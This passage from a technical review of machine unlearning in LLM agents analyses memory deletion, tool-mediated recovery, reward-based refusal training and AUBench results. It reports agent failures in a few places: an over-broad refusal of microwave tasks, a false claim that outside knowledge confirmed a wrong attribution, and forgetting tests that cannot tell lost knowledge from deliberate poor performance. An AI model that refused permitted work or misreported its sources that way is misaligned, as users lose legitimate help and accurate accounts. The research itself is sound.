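$$L(\theta) = L_{CE}(D_R) + \lambda_F\,T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\big)\right]$$

$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_R$, $p_{\theta_0}$ is the output of a frozen model with random weights, $\lambda_F$ sets the strength of forgetting, and the temperature $T$ flattens both distributions. Because of its random weights, the frozen model spreads its probability widely. If the vocabulary had four tokens and the frozen model gave each 25%, a model that gave the right answer 97% and the others 1% each would have a divergence of 1.22, which would fall to zero once it also gave each token 25%.

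Wang and colleagues want the model to be uncertain instead of confidently wrong. But a random model is a strange target, because matching it exactly would be over-unlearning. A model trained only on the retained data, which had never encountered Raven Marais, would still name a plausible profession for the mother, while a random model would be about as likely to produce a comma as a profession.

### Forgetting medical exam questions

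Wang and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter medical model that retrieved five entries per question from a memory of 2,000. The questions to be forgotten, either 100 or 1,000 of them, came from medical question-answering datasets. The table gives results for 100 questions from MedQA, a set of professional exam questions. The last column shows how well an attacker could tell from the model's loss whether a question had been in the training data, where 0.5 is chance.

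| Method | Forget set, % correct | Unseen questions, % correct | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.0 | 87.0 | 0.618 |
| NPO | 90.0 | 87.7 | 0.637 |
| Memory step only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weight step only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Both steps | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

After both steps, the agent still answered 73% of the "forgotten" questions correctly. That is also lower than it should be, because a model that had never trained on these questions should do about as well on them as on unseen questions of the same kind, around 91%. The original model already met that standard with 89.3%, and unlearning moved its accuracy further from 91%. Exam questions test general medical knowledge, so accuracy on them shows little about whether the method could remove a patient's record.

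The membership test is closer to the privacy problem, and the method did help there. But the 24.8% improvement that Wang and colleagues report is measured on a rescaled version of this score, against the weakest of the other methods. The improvement over gradient ascent is 17%. On 1,000 questions from a second dataset, MedMCQA, the method scored exactly 0.500, but the alternatives were already at 0.508 or 0.509.

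The memory step worked as designed. On MedQA, accuracy from memory fell from 78% to 14% on the forget set and rose from 54% to 56% on the retain set. On MedMCQA, accuracy on the forget set was still 30% afterward. In a staged conversation where the agent stored, used and then deleted an item, its retrieval rate for that item fell from 100% to zero.

However, the memory step lowered accuracy on the forget set in the table by only a further 1.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs. A separate comparison on MedMCQA suggests that the memory step contributes a lot. Rebuilding the memory from retained data, with the weights untouched, gave 72.0%, against 71.3% for the full method. But the caption for that comparison specifies 100 forgotten questions, while the full method's result is identical to the one reported for 1,000 questions, so the comparison may mix two experiments.

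Wang and colleagues report one diagnostic case of backflow but not how often it happens. Their staged conversation ends shortly after the deletion, so it can't show whether the fact would have returned in later sessions.

### When a tool supplies the answer

Removing information from an agent's memory and weights doesn't remove it from the web. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a company that makes a model unlearn a person and then releases it. Another developer connects the model to a search engine, which lets it find information about that person again. They call this tool-mediated recovery.

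The test used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100 famous people from RWKU. The agent's tools included web search, Wikipedia and a local database of public figures. The first three score columns show ROUGE-L recall on questions about the forgotten people, so lower is better. The last column shows the agent's scores on neighbour knowledge before and after a second stage of training.

| Method | Model alone | Agent with tools | Agent after second stage | Neighbours |
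|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.7 | 74.6 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 | 64.4 → 65.4 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 | 66.4 → 67.6 |
| Refusal tuning | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 → 61.7 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 60.6 → 55.8 |

NPO lowers the score from 57.7 to 44.6, and tools raise it to 68.6, above its original level. To check whether the agent software caused the rise, Chen and colleagues ran it with the tools switched off. The score was 45.8, so the tools account for nearly all of the rise. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rise is larger, from 28.3 for the model alone to 86.0 with tools.

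An unlearned agent that finds an answer by searching may be learning something the original model never knew, so "recovery" does not quite describe all of the gains from tools. The original model also gained 17 points from tools. When asked which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's departure from horror, it wrongly named the *Dark Tower* series, then found the correct answer, *Different Seasons*, by searching.

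In a contrasting example, the NPO model alone was asked where King was born and gave the birthplace of Robert Louis Stevenson. With tools, its search returned nothing specific, and it answered "Portland, Maine" from what it called general knowledge. The fact was evidently still in the weights, and running the model as an agent recovered it, much as rephrasing a prompt can. A rise in the score can therefore come from both information the tool supplied and information that unlearning failed to remove.

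### Training the agent not to look

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Agentic Tool Unlearning. Its first stage is any ordinary unlearning method. In the second, the agent attempts each question four times with simulated tools, and a separate language model judges every attempt, including the tool calls. Questions about the forgotten person earn these rewards:

| Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|
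| +1.0 | Refuses, or replies without revealing anything |
| +0.3 | Gives an ambiguous reply that does not clearly leak the answer |
| −0.5 | Goes looking for the answer, but nothing comes to light |
| −1.0 | Turns up information about the target along the way |
| −2.0 | Gives the answer in the final reply |

On other questions, a correct and helpful reply earns +1.0 and a needless refusal −1.0, so refusing everything does not pay. The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

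$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four attempts earn +1, −0.5, −1 and −2, the mean is −0.625 and the sample standard deviation is 1.25, so their $A_i$ values are 1.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.1. The attempt that searched and found nothing earned −0.5, but it becomes slightly more likely because its reward is above the group's mean. With two refusals in the group, it would fall below the mean. Chen and colleagues tried to include at least two safe replies in each group.

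After this stage, the NPO agent scored 47.5 with tools and 45.1 without them, so tools added 2.4 points, down from 22.8 before it. The stage removed little of the knowledge that NPO had left in the weights. The agent still called a tool on 64% of questions about forgotten people, down from 77%. The score with tools barely changed (46.7) when Chen and colleagues swapped in different search tools of the same type, but it rose to as much as 59.6 when they added instructions that forced the agent to use a tool. With the same kind of instruction, the agent without second-stage training scored 89.9.

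The second stage took 1.97 hours, on top of 0.82 hours for NPO, and lowered the score on neighbours from 60.6 to 55.8. Faster alternatives were less effective. Training the agent on fixed refusals took 1.10 hours and left a score of 59.9. Applying DPO to the best and worst attempts took 1.35 hours and left a score of 58.1, with the score on neighbours almost unchanged at 60.5.

The result also depends on the judge. The final score was 53.1 with a smaller judge and 60.0 with a slightly larger one. Chen and colleagues compared all three judges with human ratings of 72 attempts. Scores from the judge used for the main result agreed best with the human ratings, but matched them exactly in only 64% of cases.

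Some of the low scores don't clearly show forgetting. After the second stage, the agent attributed H. P. Lovecraft's *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories* to Ramsey Campbell and claimed that outside knowledge confirmed the attribution. In another case it answered "abilia", which is not a word. Both answers score zero, so they count as successes. The Lovecraft question is also arguably neighbour knowledge, since the book only influenced King.

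Only one experiment used questions that the second stage had not trained on. It covered one person, Stephen King, with 19 test questions. The score fell from 52.6 to 36.8, a difference of three answers.

### Does looking a fact up count as failing to forget it?

The usual standard for unlearning is that the model should behave like one trained only on the retained data. Such a model, given a search engine, would look up King's birthplace and report it, so an unlearned agent should do the same. An agent that declines is behaving differently from a model that never knew. Yoon, Jun and No use "unlearning" only for matching a retrained model, so they would presumably not call the second stage unlearning.

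Chen and colleagues are concerned with lookups that reveal something the model is required not to disclose, when the company releasing the model can't rely on later developers to restrict their tools. They do not say that every lookup is a failure. In their example, a writing assistant retrieves and reproduces passages from a book whose text the company had suppressed. Naming the source would not help, because the reply would still contain the restricted content.

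Whether that requirement makes sense depends on why someone wanted the deletion. A publisher could reasonably object to an assistant that copies out its novel, wherever the text came from. But if a fact is on a public web page, making one model refuse to read the page protects very little, since anyone can open it. The protection is also weak against the adversary in the paper, a developer who controls the prompts and tools and could give the retrieved page to a different model. The second stage is more useful for preventing accidental disclosure by developers.

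Refusing to use retrieved text can also be a fault. Xu and colleagues describe work on context-aware unlearning, which aims to stop a model from recalling a fact learned in training while letting it use the fact when an authorised prompt supplies it. A hospital might want this for patient records, but an agent trained to avoid the subject altogether would not use the records it was given.

A lookup is therefore better evidence of what the agent can access than of what the model remembers, so access and memory need separate scores. The agent's score without tools comes closest to measuring what the model retains, although the Portland example shows that it can miss some of it. An operator who wants to keep the agent from a source can also restrict the tool without retraining the model, but loses that option once someone else runs the agent.

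### AUBench and the reversed ranking

Lin and colleagues tested all three routes in AUBench, a benchmark that extends TOFU with a memory store and an offline search tool. They used GradDiff, NPO, or KL minimisation to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B forget ten authors. KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set.

The score is word-overlap F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. Each cell shows this score as a percentage, first for forgotten authors and then for retained authors. The full agent has both memory and search.

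| Method | Llama alone | Llama, full agent | Qwen alone | Qwen with memory | Qwen, full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – |
| GradDiff | 43.5 / 48.7 | 18.8 / 26.1 | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 19.1 / 28.5 | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 15.8 / 23.3 | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

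KL looks like the best of the three at forgetting when Qwen is tested alone, with 16.8, but it is by far the worst in the full agent, with 36.9. Lin and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone does not reliably predict how well the agent forgets.

KL had cut the score on retained authors from 43.4 to 19.1, which suggests that its low score on forgotten authors came largely from general damage. Memory seems to have helped the model answer properly again, so the apparent forgetting disappeared. The search tool can't explain the reversal, because the KL agent called it on only 0.5% of questions about forgotten authors.

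Empty replies score zero, which lowers the methods' scores by different amounts but does not change their ranking. In the full Qwen agent, 30% of replies about forgotten authors were empty after NPO, 13% after GradDiff and 0.5% after KL. Without the empty replies, the scores are about 26 for NPO, 17 for GradDiff and 37 for KL.

Empty replies matter more where the agent had search but no memory. Scores in that setting fell for both forgotten and retained authors, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. With GradDiff, 58% of Qwen's replies about forgotten authors were empty. Llama produced no empty replies, but its score on retained authors after GradDiff still fell from 48.7 to 24.8. Because search made the agents worse at questions they should answer, we can't tell from these results how much a working search tool would recover, a limit Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

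Answers that contain no correct facts can also score points for word overlap. When asked how Raven Marais's early life shaped their style, the Qwen agent with search described a different author, Simon Makoni of Harare, and scored 16.9. The full agent invented a childhood in Bangkok and scored 22.9. An answer about the wrong person can therefore score as high as KL's 16.8 on Qwen. Lin and colleagues describe a retain-only model as part of the benchmark but report no results for it, and they did not run the original models with memory or tools.

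### Did the memory contain the forgotten authors?

Lin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what was in the memory and the search tool. In a figure caption, they state that neither held any record of the ten forgotten authors. In their description of the dataset, they list records for all 200 authors in the search tool, which would include those ten. In discussing the results, they conclude that memory "restores access to target knowledge", which it could not do directly if it did not contain that knowledge.

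The scores fit the caption better. Averaged over the two models and three methods, memory raised the score for retained authors by 21.9 points and for forgotten authors by 4.0. If the store had held equally good records for both groups, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. Perhaps the benchmark contains all 200 authors but the experiments used a filtered copy.

If so, the 4-point rise needs another explanation. The model could be copying the usual phrasing of TOFU's answers from retrieved records about other authors, which would increase word overlap without adding correct facts. The records could also prompt the model to produce facts that unlearning had left in its weights. Qwen mentioned that Raven Marais's mother was a zoologist only when it had memory. It may have retained that fact, or it may have taken the profession from another author's record. Publishing the retrieved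 records alongside each answer would show which.

If the agent's memory still contained records of the target, the operator forgot to delete them. Otherwise, memory about other people can weaken unlearning, and developers would need to do more than delete every record of the target.

### Forgetting states, trajectories and environments

An agent may also need to forget something it has learned to do. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Forgetting*, divide such requests into three kinds. (They are not the group that built the ORT benchmark.)

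- Forgetting a state means no longer visiting or using a particular place or item, such as a private house that a self-driving car has learned to locate.
- Forgetting a trajectory means no longer carrying out a sequence of steps. A household robot might go to the medicine cabinet whenever its owner mentions pills, which reveals that the owner is ill. It may still visit each place along the way, but not in that order.
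- Forgetting an environment means behaving as if it were new. Their example is a delivery drone that trained in an industrial zone that is now restricted.

For a set of forgotten states $S_u$, the agent's new memory $Mem'$ must be empty for each of them, and the agent must never move into one:

$$Mem'(s) = \varnothing, \qquad T(s' \mid s, a;\, Mem') = 0 \quad \text{for all } s, s' \in S_u$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $s$ may be any state on the trajectory. The second condition is there because an agent that only lost its memory could go back and learn the same thing again.

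Ye and colleagues assume that the agent's owner can't change the language model's weights. Instead, the owner deletes the relevant memory entries, and a small second model turns the unlearning request into detailed instructions that steer the agent away from the target. They trained this second model on pairs of instructions, one that had worked and one that had failed, using a loss like DPO's.

In AlfWorld, a simulated household described in text, an agent using GPT-4o-mini avoided the forbidden items on the first attempt in 98% of cases. Its success rate on other tasks fell only from 95% to 93%. In a grid world, forgetting an environment raised the average number of steps to finish a task there from 20.5 to 57.4 and left the step counts in other environments unchanged. But any increase in steps counted as successful forgetting, so the test can't distinguish an agent that has lost its knowledge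 from one that follows an instruction to perform badly.

The failures resemble those of form-dependent unlearning. When asked to forget heating tasks, each model had to work out from a description which tasks that included. Claude 3 Haiku interpreted the request too narrowly and still put a hot mug in a cabinet, missing that the mug had to be heated first. GPT-4o-mini interpreted it too broadly and refused to put objects in the microwave even when the task involved no heating.

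Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the agent's behaviour can differ from that of an agent that never had the information. The bound shrinks to zero as the second model approaches its optimum, but only if the best possible instruction would make the two agents behave identically, which is the point in doubt. An instruction to avoid a house also has to identify the house, so the agent still receives information about what it is meant to have forgotten.

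### No agent method that targets representations

The agent studies that train weights all use objectives based on the model's outputs. Synchronized Backflow Unlearning trains the model to match a random model's output probabilities. Chen and colleagues first apply gradient ascent, DPO, refusal tuning or NPO, then train with rewards based on the agent's text and tool calls. The methods in AUBench (GradDiff, KL and NPO) also train on output probabilities. *Secure Forgetting* does not change the weights.

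None of these four studies uses representation-level unlearning in an agent, and neither do any of the agent studies in Xu and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to 25 August 2026. RMU, Align-then-Unlearn and the other internal methods have results only for models without memory or tools.

The effect of unlearning methods on an agent is hard to predict, because a retrieved page becomes part of the prompt. RMU trains the model to scramble its hidden states on text about the target, which would include a retrieved page about Stephen King if he were the target. RMU might therefore stop the agent from using the page. Output-level training on questions and answers is less likely to have this effect. If RMU does block the page, it would also block uses that the operator wants to allow, such as summarising a document supplied by a user. A test would need to compare the same unlearned model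 with no page, with a page about the target and with a page about a neighbouring concept.
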